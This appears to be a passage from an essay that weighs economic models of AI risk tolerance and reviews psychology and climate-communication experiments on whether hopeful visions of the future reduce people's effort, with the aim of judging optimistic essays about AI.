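The kind of benefit a positive vision promises therefore matters as much as how optimistic the vision is. In Jones's model with γ at 2, infinite wealth justifies a 7% risk of extinction, while 10% growth with a halved death rate justifies 29%. Promises of abundance thus give a well-off reader little reason to accept more danger, but predictions of cured diseases, such as those in Amodei's essay, can give her a strong reason to want AI sooner, even if she doesn't underestimate the risk.

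Bostrom's formula suggests that the promise of a longer life can justify more risk, but that extra years beyond the first few centuries make little difference. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If success would give people 60 years instead of 40, they should wait about 19 years for the risk to fall. If it would give them 1,400 years, they should wait 9.4, and if it would give them a million, 9.1. Both models calculate what a consistent person should accept, which may be far from what readers would accept. Häggström guesses that most people would think it mad to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

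The same large benefit can also be a reason to wait. When success is worth far more than life today, the chance of achieving it matters most, and delay improves that chance whenever it removes more danger than it adds. In Bostrom's model, someone facing a 50% risk should wait if safety research reduces that risk by more than about 2% a year. The threshold rises to about 9% a year at a 20% risk and about 37% a year at a 5% risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds pauses to Jones's model and, after correcting a code error in 2025, reports that pausing first is best under some assumptions.

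For someone who cares about humanity's whole future, individual deaths hardly affect the best time to launch. The drawback of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, might end civilisation first. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs that background danger against the risk of launching, and concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If the background danger were 0.1% a year (an invented figure), Bostrom's formula would lengthen the wait from 9.4 years to about 38, and the risk at launch would be about 1%.

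Even a reader who cares only about people alive today, and wants the cures as soon as possible, has a reason to support safety research. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best wait before launch shortens from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to 3%. The letter-writer who wants a cure for her mother could therefore still ask her member of parliament for more alignment funding.

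## Experiments on imagining a good future

### Expecting success and enjoying the thought of it

Gabriele Oettingen, a psychologist at New York University and the University of Hamburg, studies what people do after they have enjoyed imagining a future benefit, whereas Jones and Bostrom calculate how a consistent person should respond to the promise of one. Her experiments are not about AI, but they are the main reason to think that a pleasant picture of the future can reduce people's effort even when it doesn't change their beliefs about the danger.

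Oettingen distinguishes an expectation, which is a judgement that a wanted event is likely, from a positive fantasy, which is a pleasant image of that event. A student can often imagine passing an exam while expecting to fail it. Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001) use the distinction to explain how people commit to goals. The theory is that a fantasy lets people enjoy success before they have achieved it, so the work seems less necessary and the obstacles don't come to mind.

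Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, followed 83 male students in Munich who were about to graduate and had no job offer yet. They asked the students how likely they were to find a suitable job, and how often they had pleasant and unpleasant daydreams about starting work. Two years later, they reached 40 of the students. Thirteen had received no offers, 12 had received one and 15 had received more. Students who had rated their chances higher received more offers and had higher salaries. Those who had reported more frequent pleasant daydreams sent out fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less.

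Three more studies followed 83 American students who had a crush on someone, 117 psychology students with an exam two days away, and 51 patients about to have a hip replaced. The table gives correlations between each way of thinking and what happened later, with the other way of thinking held constant. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| What happened later | Expecting success | Positive fantasy |
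|---|---|---|
| Job offers | 0.41 | −0.39 |
| Job applications sent | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| Relationship with the crush | 0.55 | −0.23 |
| Effort put into studying | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Improvement in course grade | 0.21 | −0.16 |
| Movement of the new hip | 0.27 | −0.43 |

The pattern is consistent, but some of the estimates are uncertain. With only 40 graduates, a correlation of −0.39 is compatible with anything from about −0.08 to −0.63. The figures for romance and grades both shrink to −0.10 when expectations are not held constant. Nobody told the participants what to daydream about, so a graduate with poor prospects may have daydreamed to console himself. The hip study is the most convincing because physiotherapists rated the patients' recovery, and the relationship held after Oettingen and Mayer allowed for sex, weight and the state of the hip before surgery.

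The column on expectations does not show that people who believe AI will go well work harder to make it go well. A graduate who expects a job is partly judging his own ability, so in the effort model his belief belongs mostly to a, how effective he thinks his effort is, and not to p0, the chance of success if he does nothing. Even so, the confident graduates sent out no more applications than the others. Oettingen and Mayer suggest that these graduates felt a few would be enough, and in the model someone with a high a may behave this way.

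Two raters also scored how idealised the hip patients' written fantasies were, but these scores did not predict recovery once the researchers controlled for how positive the fantasies had felt to the patients. If this carries over to essays about AI, the effect of a positive vision will depend on how much readers enjoy it, which researchers won't be able to tell from the text.

### Lower energy and smaller donations

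To find out whether fantasies cause low effort, researchers have to tell people what to imagine. Kappes and Oettingen (2011) did this in four experiments, reported in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*. In two of them, they measured energy by systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading), which rises when people prepare for effort.

In one experiment, 164 female students pictured themselves in a beautiful pair of high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined how much everyone admired them, while the rest questioned whether the shoes were really so wonderful. Blood pressure fell by 1.7 points among the women who imagined being admired and rose by 0.2 among the doubters. The difference is small, given that individual changes ranged from −29 to +21. In another experiment, 50 students imagined an essay contest with a $200 prize. Those who imagined winning felt less energetic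 (2.18 on a five-point scale) than those who imagined things going badly (2.75).

In a third experiment, forty students imagined the coming week and came back at the end of it to report how well they had coped. Those who had imagined an ideal week felt less energetic at the start, and later reported coping less well, than those who had imagined the week however they liked. The coping figures look odd, though, because the comparison group averaged 6.57 on a scale that stops at 7, with a standard deviation of 1.26. This is possible only if at least one person scored very low and the rest averaged close to the maximum.

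In the last experiment, Kappes and Oettingen gave dry crackers to 80 students who had not drunk anything for four hours, then let half of them drink water. Each student imagined either getting an A in an exam or drinking a glass of iced water. Among students who had drunk water, blood pressure fell by 7.1 points after the fantasy about the exam and by 1.6 after the one about water. Among those who were still thirsty, it fell by 4.5 points after the fantasy about water and did not change after the one about the exam. Fantasies seem to relax people most when they are about what those people want most at the time. If so, a description of a cure for Alzheimer's would sap more energy from the letter-writer, whose mother has the disease, than from a reader whose family is healthy.

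Feeling relaxed for a few minutes doesn't mean that someone will give up on taking action. The studies closest to that decision are in Kappes, Sharma and Oettingen (2013), *Positive fantasies dampen charitable giving when many resources are demanded*, because participants imagined the end of a public crisis instead of a personal success. In the first study, 81 students read a newspaper article about people in Sierra Leone who had no access to pain medication, and all of them then imagined that the crisis was over. Half dwelt on the best thing about this, and half described the situation as factually as they could. The researchers then asked for a donation of either $1 or $25. In a later study, 172 American adults imagined the end of the flood danger after Hurricane Irene, and the researchers asked them to raise money for sandbags by watching advertisements.

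| Request | Agreed after an idealised picture | Agreed after a factual picture |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 75% | 55% |
| $25 | 5% | 29% |
| 5 minutes | 91% | 84% |
| 60 minutes | 45% | 65% |

Imagining the ideal outcome of the hurricane crisis reduced agreement only when the request was large. People who had imagined it also tended to say that an hour was too demanding. In a study of volunteering with 133 students, those who had fantasised pledged 0.06 hours a week to a charity that had made little progress, while those who had crossed out letters on a page instead pledged 0.64 hours. When the charity had already made a lot of progress, the two groups pledged about the same.

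These samples are small. Each group in the donation study had about 20 students, so 5% is one student and 29% is six. The difference for 60 minutes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). The participants only made pledges, which the researchers later told them they would not have to keep. But the comparison between idealised and factual pictures is useful, because both groups imagined that the crisis was over. Enjoying the idealised picture apparently put people off giving, so a dry description of a good future might do no harm. Kappes and colleagues also suggest that people who imagine an ideal world may assume that "others would solve the problem", which is close to what critics of positive visions expect of the letter-writer.

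*Wishful Information Preference* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2012) found that positive fantasies led people to prefer information in favour of an option over information against it. So a reader who has enjoyed an essay about abundance might look for more like it and skip essays about alignment.

### Optimistic words and economic decline

Sevincer, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *Positive Thinking About the Future in Newspaper Reports and Presidential Addresses*, tried to extend these findings to whole societies. They used a word-counting program to give high scores to texts with many positive and future-tense words and few negative or past-tense ones. They scored 99 *USA Today* articles about the financial crisis, published between August 2007 and June 2009. After more positive articles, the Dow Jones share index did worse over the next week (a standardised coefficient of −0.26, where 0 means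 no relationship) and perhaps over the next month (−0.18, p = 0.07). Falls in the index did not predict more positive articles. In American presidents' 21 inaugural addresses from 1933 to 2009, more positive language predicted worse growth and employment over the following term (−0.55).

A serious problem with the measure is that it doesn't separate fantasies from expectations. One of the passages that counted as positive describes the head of General Motors' "unshakable belief that things will get better soon enough". That is an expectation, and expectations predicted success in Oettingen and Mayer's studies. Even with a perfect measure, the study would cover only 21 presidencies, in which wars, oil prices and central banks mattered far more than the tone of a speech. Sevincer and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causes. Their findings give almost no reason to think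 that optimistic essays about AI would make a society neglect its risks.

### Adding the obstacle

Oettingen's research also offers a remedy. In mental contrasting, people imagine a wanted outcome and then the obstacles that stand in its way. Thinking about the obstacles is supposed to make people work for the outcome instead of just enjoying the thought of it. Cross and Sheffield (2019) combined 12 studies, with 1,528 people in total, that tested whether mental contrasting helps people exercise more, eat better or stop smoking. It improved their behaviour by 0.28 standard deviations over up to four weeks (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.43). In the five studies that followed people for up to three months, the effect was 0.38. These improvements are modest, and they concern habits that people can change by themselves.

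A positive vision could use the same method by describing the good future and then explaining that nobody yet knows how to align a system powerful enough to produce it. But according to *Mental contrasting and energization transfer to low expectancy tasks* (Sevincer, 2023), mental contrasting leads people to work harder if they expect to succeed and to hold back if they don't. If so, such a vision would encourage readers who think alignment can be solved and discourage fatalists. Defenders of positive visions hope to help fatalists most, so the vision would also have to give these readers a reason to think the problem can be solved.

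The evidence that contrasting discourages people with low expectations has recently weakened. FORRT lists one attempt to replicate the 2012 study *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, by Milyavskaya and colleagues in 2026, and records it as a failure. Among people with low expectations, those who had used mental contrasting did not differ significantly from those who had done an irrelevant exercise (p = 0.34). The failure concerns only this part of the theory, not whether positive fantasies reduce effort or whether contrasting helps people who are confident.

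Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues (2005) report in *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* that how strongly people commit also depends on their chances of success when they imagine a feared future and contrast it with the good things about the present. A warning about AI that reminds readers what they already have could therefore have some of the same effect as a positive vision with an obstacle added.

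Asking people how likely they are to succeed may be enough to keep imagined success from hurting their performance. Oettingen and Mayer describe a 1981 experiment by Sherman and colleagues in which people imagined succeeding or failing at anagrams before they tried them. Those who imagined success did worse if nobody had asked them to predict how well they would do, but better if they had made a prediction. An essay on the AI future could easily ask its readers to write down the chance that the world it describes will come about. This might also help with the dropped condition, since a reader who has to give a number may ask what it depends on.

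### Imagining a better society

Thinking about an ideal society, instead of one's own ambitions, seems to have the opposite effect. *Functions of Utopia* (2018), by the psychologist Julian Fernando and colleagues, distinguishes three things a utopia can give people: a reason to change their society, a standard for criticising it, and an escape from it. People who thought more about ideal societies tended to report all three. People prompted to imagine an ideal society became more willing to criticise their own society and to act to change it. A further experiment suggested that this was partly due to mental contrasting, in which people compared their own society with the ideal one.

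These findings support the reply that picturing a good future keeps people engaged. *Greens or Space Invaders* (2020), the second paper by Fernando and colleagues, matters more for AI because it compared two kinds of utopia that people commonly imagine: an ecological one, in which people live close to nature, and a science-fiction one, in which advanced technology meets people's needs. Thinking about the ecological utopia motivated people more to change society than thinking about the science-fiction one did.

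Most positive visions of AI resemble the science-fiction utopia. Amodei's and Altman's essays describe a world transformed by technology that most of their readers have no part in making. The ecological utopia makes it much clearer what an ordinary person should do differently. So the finding that utopias motivate people may apply least to positive visions of AI, even though their defenders might cite it. This doesn't show that science-fiction utopias make people complacent, since one vision can motivate people less than another without reducing anyone's effort. The researchers also asked about changing society in general, which someone could be eager to do without thinking about AI risk.

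For *Collective Futures* (2013), the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as successful action on climate change or the legalisation of marijuana. Participants judged how that society would differ from today's in its technology, crime and inequality, and in the character and values of its people. Support for the change today was consistently linked only to expecting people to be warmer and more moral, and not to expecting more advanced technology. This is a correlation, and people who already favour a policy may assume that it will make others kinder. But it suggests that a vision of AI might win more support for careful development by describing how people would treat each other than by listing cures. Readers would also have to believe that careful development is what leads to that society.

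### Co-writing a personal future

In the experiments so far, people either made up their own futures or followed a short prompt. In *The As-If Machine* (October 2026), an AI system helped participants connect a society's future with their own lives. Its science-funding experiment had 1,007 American participants. One group spent about six minutes writing a story with the AI, which suggested the next few words whenever they paused. In the story, they had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. A second group read about a girl whose cancer had been cured by a new treatment. A third group wrote with the AI about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours. The satellite experiment had 894 participants. Its ready-made story described the disruption after a cyberattack.

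The table sets the personal story's advantage over the ready-made one beside its advantage over unrelated writing, in standard deviations.

| | Closeness, against the ready-made story | Closeness, against unrelated writing | Attitudes, against the ready-made story | Attitudes, against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

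Both personal stories were about bad futures, so the experiments don't test positive visions directly. But the story about the girl is a hopeful one about a medical cure, which previous researchers had used to encourage support for science. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a rough estimate of its effect. The story made science funding feel about 0.44 standard deviations closer than unrelated writing did, but it had effectively no effect on attitudes (about −0.06). It therefore made research seem more relevant to people's lives without making them more supportive of it. AI essays that promise cures could easily have the same result, though the girl's story was about one patient and not a future society.

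Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story improved attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the story about the girl, but it made almost no difference among those who knew more. Newcomers were also easier to influence at the Harvard event on AI risk, so experiments on the general public will probably overestimate how much a vision affects safety researchers.

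Some participants complained that the personal side of the story drew too much of their attention. One said that they had thought about science funding in their own life more than about funding overall. Such complaints made up 13% of the substantive criticism in the first experiment. Similarly, a vision that helps the letter-writer picture her mother's recovery could leave her thinking about her mother rather than about how governments should regulate AI. Detail could also make a story less believable. The 14-month wait helped some participants imagine the problem, but others didn't believe it, and one participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

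The researchers measured all outcomes by self-report immediately after the task. In the satellite experiment, participants' stated willingness to vote against politicians who cut security funding was 0.41 standard deviations higher than with the ready-made story, but nobody checked whether they voted that way. The researchers recommend testing positive futures and following people over time.

### Why the findings conflict

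Oettingen studied personal goals and Fernando studied collective ones, but the charity experiments suggest that this doesn't explain their different results. The distinction might seem to matter because a graduate who imagines having a job gets some of the pleasure of having it, while someone who imagines a just society still has to live in an unjust one. Yet untreated pain in Sierra Leone and flooding after a hurricane are public problems, and imagining them solved still made people less willing to make a large contribution. So a vision of AI can still have the effect Oettingen found, even if it describes everyone's future.

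How people use the picture seems to matter more. In the charity experiments, the researchers told people to dwell on the best part of the solution and to let their minds go. Fernando's participants seem to have used their ideal society to find fault with the real one. Both research programmes include mental contrasting, and in both it helps turn imagination into effort. The difference in how people use the picture would also explain why a factual description of the solved crisis did less damage than an idealised one.

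Some of the conflict may also arise because researchers measured different things. Fernando's studies relied mainly on what people said they would do, and saying so takes little effort. The charity participants also only made promises, but they had to say yes or no to a specific amount. After an idealised picture, they refused more often when asked for $25 or an hour, but not when asked for $1 or five minutes. When Oettingen and Reininger (2016) claim that fantasies reduce effort, they likewise limit the claim to goals that are hard to reach. A person could therefore say that she wants society to change, sign a petition and still refuse to do anything that takes up an evening. Kappes and colleagues similarly suggest that positive fantasies might help a candidate among voters already in the booth, but make people less likely to make time to vote.

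On this account, a positive vision of AI would have little effect on survey answers about regulation and would do more harm to commitments such as changing careers. The letter, which takes about an hour, falls somewhere in between. Kappes and colleagues also speculate that positive fantasies could help retain people who have already committed, such as donors who pay automatically every month. That would support the reply about engagement, but only for people who are already involved.

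An experiment could separate these explanations by having everyone read the same vision of AI and then either enjoy it or compare it with the present. The researchers would then ask them for five minutes or an hour of their time. Oettingen is an author of all the fantasy studies described above, and the psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima is an author of all three papers on imagined societies, so it would help if someone from neither group ran the experiment. Researchers have tried a related exercise on climate change, in which people write letters from the future.

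For AI, even comparing the vision with the present might not have the effect defenders hope for. Someone who compares an ecological utopia with her own society notices pollution and wants less of it, but if she compares Amodei's future with her own society, she notices disease. If the comparison motivates the letter-writer, she may write to her member of parliament after all, to ask for faster AI development. She would ask for safer AI only if the vision presented unsolved alignment, and not just the lack of a cure, as an obstacle to her mother's recovery.

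## Experiments on hopeful messages about climate change

Researchers have tested hopeful messages about climate change far more often than hopeful messages about AI. Both dangers threaten everyone, and one person's effort barely affects either. Campaigners on both argue about whether to frighten people or encourage them, and climate campaigners call hope that soothes people into doing nothing "hopium".

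The comparison with AI has limits, though. Floods and wildfires already show people what climate change does, so readers of a hopeful article also see news of the damage. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so a reader of Amodei's essay has less to weigh against its optimism. Wanting a safe climate also gives people a reason to oppose the cause of the danger, because getting there means no longer burning coal and oil. In most positive visions of AI, the technology that cures diseases is the same one that might kill everyone, and wanting the cures can be a reason to build it faster. A hopeful message that does no harm in a climate experiment could therefore still make readers complacent about AI.

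### Good news about emissions

In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested whether news of this kind motivates people. Its 431 participants read an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress in reducing emissions. Compared with people who read the pessimistic message, those who read the optimistic one saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves, felt less distressed about it and were less motivated to do anything about it. The optimistic message also didn't make people feel more capable of solving the problem.

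These are the steps that critics of positive visions expect: the danger seems smaller to a reader, she worries less, and she does less. But the optimistic message did worse only than a pessimistic message, not than the neutral one. If the letter-writer reads Amodei's essay instead of a warning about AI, she may end up not writing to her member of parliament. This experiment gives little reason to think that the essay would reduce her motivation if she would otherwise have read something unrelated to AI, such as a recipe.

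It is also unclear whether these readers were complacent. A halt in the growth of emissions is evidence that the danger is smaller than it might have been, so some drop in concern was reasonable. But flat emissions still add carbon dioxide to the air every year, so a reader who concluded that the problem was going away had misunderstood the news. The experiment can't distinguish between these two reactions. An experiment using news that a company's latest AI model misbehaves less often in tests would have the same problem.

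In a separate survey of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding found that motivation to act on climate change was strongly correlated with negative emotions but much more weakly with hope. Other surveys suggest that the link between hope and motivation depends on what people are hopeful about.

### Hope that rests on action and hope that rests on denial

Maria Ojala, a Swedish researcher, asked in 2012 whether hope about the climate is more than an illusion. According to NAAEE's *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues*, a summary for environmental educators, she defined hope as what people think and feel when a good outcome seems within reach. She distinguished constructive hope, which is based on seeing what can be done, from hope based on denying how serious the problem is.

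Ojala surveyed 723 teenagers and 381 young adults in Sweden. Those with more constructive hope did more for the environment, even after she controlled for their values, knowledge, gender and the influence of people around them. Those whose hope rested on denial did less, but after the same adjustments this held only for the teenagers.

An American survey divided doubt in the same way. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024), an opinion piece, gives examples of the statements participants rated. "Humanity will rise to the occasion" expressed constructive hope, and "nature will take care of it" expressed false hope. Constructive doubt meant agreeing that most people are unwilling to act, while fatalistic doubt meant believing that humans can't affect the climate at all. Constructive hope and constructive doubt both went with greater willingness to sign petitions, support climate policies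 and contact government officials, while false hope and fatalistic doubt went with less. So people can doubt that others will act and still be willing to act themselves, provided they think human action makes a difference.

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change. Engagement included anything from eating less meat to supporting a carbon tax. Across the 39 studies that measured hope, more hopeful people were slightly more engaged, with a correlation of 0.18. The table shows how much this correlation depended on what people were hopeful about.

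| What people are hopeful about | Studies | Correlation with engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Actions they could take, alone or with others | 7 | 0.40 |
| A goal, or a scientific or political solution | 13 | 0.26 |
| The climate, after reading or watching a message | 9 | 0.25 |
| Life in general | 3 | 0.20 |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 |
| The problem being minor or solving itself | 5 | −0.40 |

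A study that only asked people how hopeful they were about AI would mix all of these together. Two readers could finish the same essay equally hopeful, one because she had learned of a way to help and the other because she now thought the danger was imaginary.

None of these correlations shows that hope causes action. All the surveys measured hope and engagement at a single point in time, and people who join a campaign may become hopeful because they joined. Believing that action works (efficacy) could also produce both. Geiger and colleagues mention research in which the connection between hope and engagement disappeared or reversed once researchers controlled for efficacy.

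### Hope for a technical fix

The closest climate equivalent of "AI will solve it" is the promise of a technical fix, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air or particles that reflect sunlight into space. Someone who expects such a fix to work has a reason to care less about cutting emissions, even if they accept that climate change is dangerous.

Geiger and colleagues had to group hope for scientific solutions with hope for political ones, so their surveys provide little evidence about how people with the first kind of hope behave. People who were hopeful about either tended to be more engaged. Hope was associated with less engagement in the group that included people who expected "nonhuman forces" to solve the problem. A reader who trusts researchers to solve alignment seems closer to the people who hope for a scientific solution, while one who assumes that any sufficiently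 intelligent machine will be kind seems closer to those who expect nonhuman forces to solve climate change.

Hoping for a technical fix is also more dangerous with AI than with climate change. People can build a machine that removes carbon dioxide without burning more coal, but AI systems that could do much of the research on alignment would be powerful, and someone would have to align them first. If hoping for this kind of help makes people less careful, they may build those systems too early.

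### The average effect of a hopeful message

To find out whether hope changes behaviour, researchers have to raise it in some people and not in others. Geiger and colleagues also combined 33 experiments of this kind. On average, they raised hope by 0.31 standard deviations but engagement by only 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.17). Frightening messages about environmental and social concerns had a similar effect, 0.06, in Bigsby and Albarracín's review. Short texts on such subjects seem to have little effect, whether they are hopeful or frightening.

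The results differed between kinds of message. Positive numbers in the table mean more engagement.

| What the message or activity did | Number tested | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gave people a long training course or simulation | 2 | 0.49 |
| Showed that the reader could make a difference | 2 | 0.18 |
| Stressed how important the problem is | 6 | 0.12 |
| Showed that society could solve the problem | 12 | 0.05 |
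| Combined several of these | 8 | 0.04 |
| Promised that action would keep conditions as they are | 3 | −0.19 |

The largest effect is also one of the least reliable, because neither study of a long activity had a control group. The researchers only compared participants before and after the activity, and people who sign up for climate training might have become more active anyway.

Both messages about making a difference came from a single experiment, and their effect could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Even so, this kind of message matters for the letter-writer. *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism* (Feldman and Hart, 2015) compared a text that described only the harm from climate change with texts that also stressed that citizens can take part in politics, that officials respond to them, or that political action helps the climate. An essay on AI could include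 the same points about writing to her member of parliament, but Amodei and Altman write mainly about what the machines will do.

The most common kind of hopeful message, which said that society could solve climate change, had almost no effect in either direction. This is mild evidence against the worry about complacency, since such a message could easily have made people feel that others were dealing with the problem, but it is also disappointing for defenders of positive visions.

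The researchers compared the messages that had a negative effect with texts about severe damage rather than neutral texts, as Hornsey and Fielding did in their experiment. The frightening texts may therefore have raised engagement without the hopeful ones lowering it. These hopeful messages also promised only that things would stay much as they are. Geiger and colleagues point out that the studies did not test the extra benefits of climate action, such as better health and new jobs. Positive visions of AI consist largely of benefits, so the average of 0.08 is weak evidence of their effect.

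It is unclear whether hope caused the successes. Messages that raised hope more also seemed to raise engagement more, but this relationship disappeared when Geiger and colleagues left out one study with unusually large effects. The successful messages may have worked by making action seem worthwhile, as the extended parallel process model predicts, and made people hopeful as a side effect.

These experiments barely test the claim that hope keeps people engaged for years. Only three of the 24 experimental studies measured engagement at a later time, and hardly any recruited campaigners.

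### Reading about a greener world and imagining one

A few experiments come closer to testing a positive vision because they describe the world after people have dealt with climate change. *Can you picture it?* (Troy, Norman and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 382 Americans to four groups that read short blog posts. One group read "Our Bright Climate Future", which described a 2040 in which people had come together, banned fossil fuels and given legal protection to animals and water. Another read "Our Dark Climate Future", which described the heat, floods and disease that would follow if people failed to do this. The third group read both texts, and the fourth read about washing their hands.

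The posts made no significant difference to how likely people said they were to take part in climate action over the next year. On a seven-point scale, the average was 3.78 after the post about a bright future, 4.20 after the one about a dark future, 3.68 after both and 3.65 after the post on handwashing. With about 95 people in each group, the bright post could have raised the score by up to half a point or lowered it by up to a third of a point compared with the handwashing post.

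The bright post also did not achieve its more immediate aim, since it left people no better able to imagine a good future, and not significantly more hopeful, than the post on handwashing. Readers argued with it in their heads more than with the handwashing post (3.57 against 2.86), though handwashing gives people little to argue about.

If the reply about fatalism is right, a positive vision should help people who think they can do little about the danger, but in this experiment they benefited least. The bright post raised hope only among readers who already had more than average faith in collective action, and those with little faith in it were the ones who argued back. Troy and colleagues estimate that this arguing lowered their intention to act by 0.16 points, while readers with a lot of faith in collective action showed no such loss. This estimate is partly correlational, and people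 who dislike climate action may both argue with the post and refuse to act. Still, fatalists may not believe a post that says everything turned out well.

People have less reason to argue with a future they invent themselves. In *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024) asked Americans who accepted that humans cause climate change to imagine a future in which people had largely dealt with it, or one in which they had not. Participants chose three pictures that fitted that future and wrote about it for at least three minutes. In a second experiment, another group wrote about the present state of the Earth. The table gives each group's average on seven-point scales.

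| Task | Hope | Fear | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (413 people)** | | | |
| Imagine a good future | 3.62 | 3.80 | 4.01 |
| Imagine a bad future | 3.06 | 4.15 | 3.80 |
| No task | 3.40 | 3.81 | 3.63 |
| **Second experiment (444 people)** | | | |
| Imagine a good future | 3.74 | 3.39 | 3.62 |
| Imagine a bad future | 2.79 | 4.40 | 3.96 |
| Think about the present | 2.85 | 4.22 | 3.93 |
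| No task | 3.18 | 3.43 | 3.35 |

Daysh and colleagues conclude that imagining a good future raised intentions in the first experiment, but in the second it increased hope and reduced fear, and the two effects cancelled out. But their statistical method compares each group with the average of all the groups in the analysis, including the people who had just frightened themselves. Compared directly with people who had no task, those who imagined a good future were hardly less afraid, and their intentions were 0.27 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

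The group that thought about the present had higher intentions than the group with no task, by 0.58 points, without imagining any future. This makes the results harder to read as a success for positive visions, because the gain from picturing a green world may come from spending five minutes on the subject. Similarly, someone who spends five minutes thinking about AI because of an optimistic essay may be more willing to act than someone who has not thought about it, but less willing than someone who spends that time on how things stand today.

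In both experiments, intentions to act correlated more strongly with fear (0.43 and 0.48) than with hope (0.23 and 0.18). The same was true of negative emotions in Hornsey and Fielding's survey.

### Letters from 2050

A vision of the future may be more persuasive when it comes from someone the reader loves. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested this idea with American parents whose youngest child was 15 or under. One group read a plain policy report about life in 2050. Another read a letter that an AI model had written in the voice of a person living then. The third group gave their child's name, age and location, and read a letter in that child's voice. All three groups read about both a future in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had not, so the experiment can test whether a personal letter works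 better than a report, but not whether a good future works better than a bad one.

The letters had no detectable effect on parents' support for climate policies or on their donations. Compared with the report, the stranger's letter changed support for a package of climate policies by −0.01 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18), and the child's letter changed it by −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14). Parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. The share who did so was three and four percentage points higher with the letters, but these differences could be due to chance.

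These estimates include only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures, with 659 in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups. The parents who stayed with the letters may therefore have been unusually interested in the subject. If so, this should have biased the results in favor of the letters, which makes the letters' failure more convincing.

The letters made parents feel more for people living in 2050, by about 0.6 points. They also widened the gap between how good the desirable future seemed and how bad the other one seemed. But they made the desirable future seem less likely, by 0.42 points after the stranger's letter and 0.30 after the child's. People are supposed to think an outcome more likely when they can picture it easily (the availability heuristic), which would suggest the reverse. However, parents did not find the letters more vivid than the report, and reading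 about failure next to success may have reminded them how hard success would be. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so another experiment would have to confirm the result.

In the same unplanned analysis, parents who rated the desirable future one point more favourably supported the climate policies by 0.62 points more. This correlation does not prove that an attractive future wins support, because someone who already favours a carbon tax will naturally like a future in which the country adopted one. The letters did make the desirable future more attractive, but support for the policies did not rise.

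Parents who thought the desirable future more likely also supported the policies more, by 0.25 points for each point of likelihood. This is only weak evidence against the effort model's prediction that people try less when they believe success will come anyway, because the question described the desirable future as one in which most of the public supports the policy. People often expect others to agree with them, so parents who supported the policy may have rated that future more likely for that reason. A question about whether AI will cure diseases would measure something quite different.

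### Gloom, anger and costly action

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested a gloomy message and ten other approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. None of the eleven described a good future, although one asked people to write a letter to a child who would read it in the future.

The gloomy message raised the proportion of people willing to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other approach. But it reduced the number of trees people earned in a tedious task, which involved searching pages of numbers for particular combinations. The researchers paid for one real tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight. No approach increased the number of trees, and several lowered it, including the letter to a future child, which had raised support for climate policies the most. The gloomy message also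 made people who doubted climate change less supportive of policies to address it.

In the charity experiments by Kappes and colleagues, fantasizing about an ideal outcome made people less likely to agree to large requests but not to small ones. Here, a gloomy climate message made people more likely to take an easy action and less likely to take a demanding one. So if an optimistic essay on AI left people willing to sign petitions but unwilling to change careers, that would not prove that its optimism was the cause.

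Another possible explanation is that participants ran out of patience, since the approaches that reduced tree planting took the longest and the tree-planting task came last. When Vlasceanu and colleagues accounted for time, some of the harmful effects remained, but five other approaches appeared to increase tree planting. More than half of the control group had already finished all eight pages of the task, which left little room for any message to increase tree planting. In a related experiment, behavioural scientists tried to predict the effects on tree planting in the United States and did no better than if they had assumed that nothing would work. It is therefore probably a mistake to feel sure how an essay on AI will affect its readers.

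In the draft paper *Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine and colleagues, 2025), the Harvard economist Stefanie Stantcheva and her co-authors studied emotion apart from any promise about the future. They ran an experiment with more than 3,500 Americans just before the 2024 presidential election. Some participants watched footage of lakes, mountains and an eagle, set to peaceful music, and answered questions that invited them to be optimistic. Others watched videos about a California wildfire that blamed a negligent power company and a government that had let it off lightly.

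The peaceful videos made people calmer, happier and less pessimistic about trade and immigration, but did not significantly change which policies they wanted. The angry videos increased support for tariffs, for restricting immigration and for redistributing income. So a pleasant mood can improve how people see an issue without changing the policies they want. If AI is similar, the letter-writer may feel better about the technology after reading Amodei's essay and still want the same regulations. Nobody measured whether the calmer participants would put less effort into getting the policies they wanted, which matters more for her letter.

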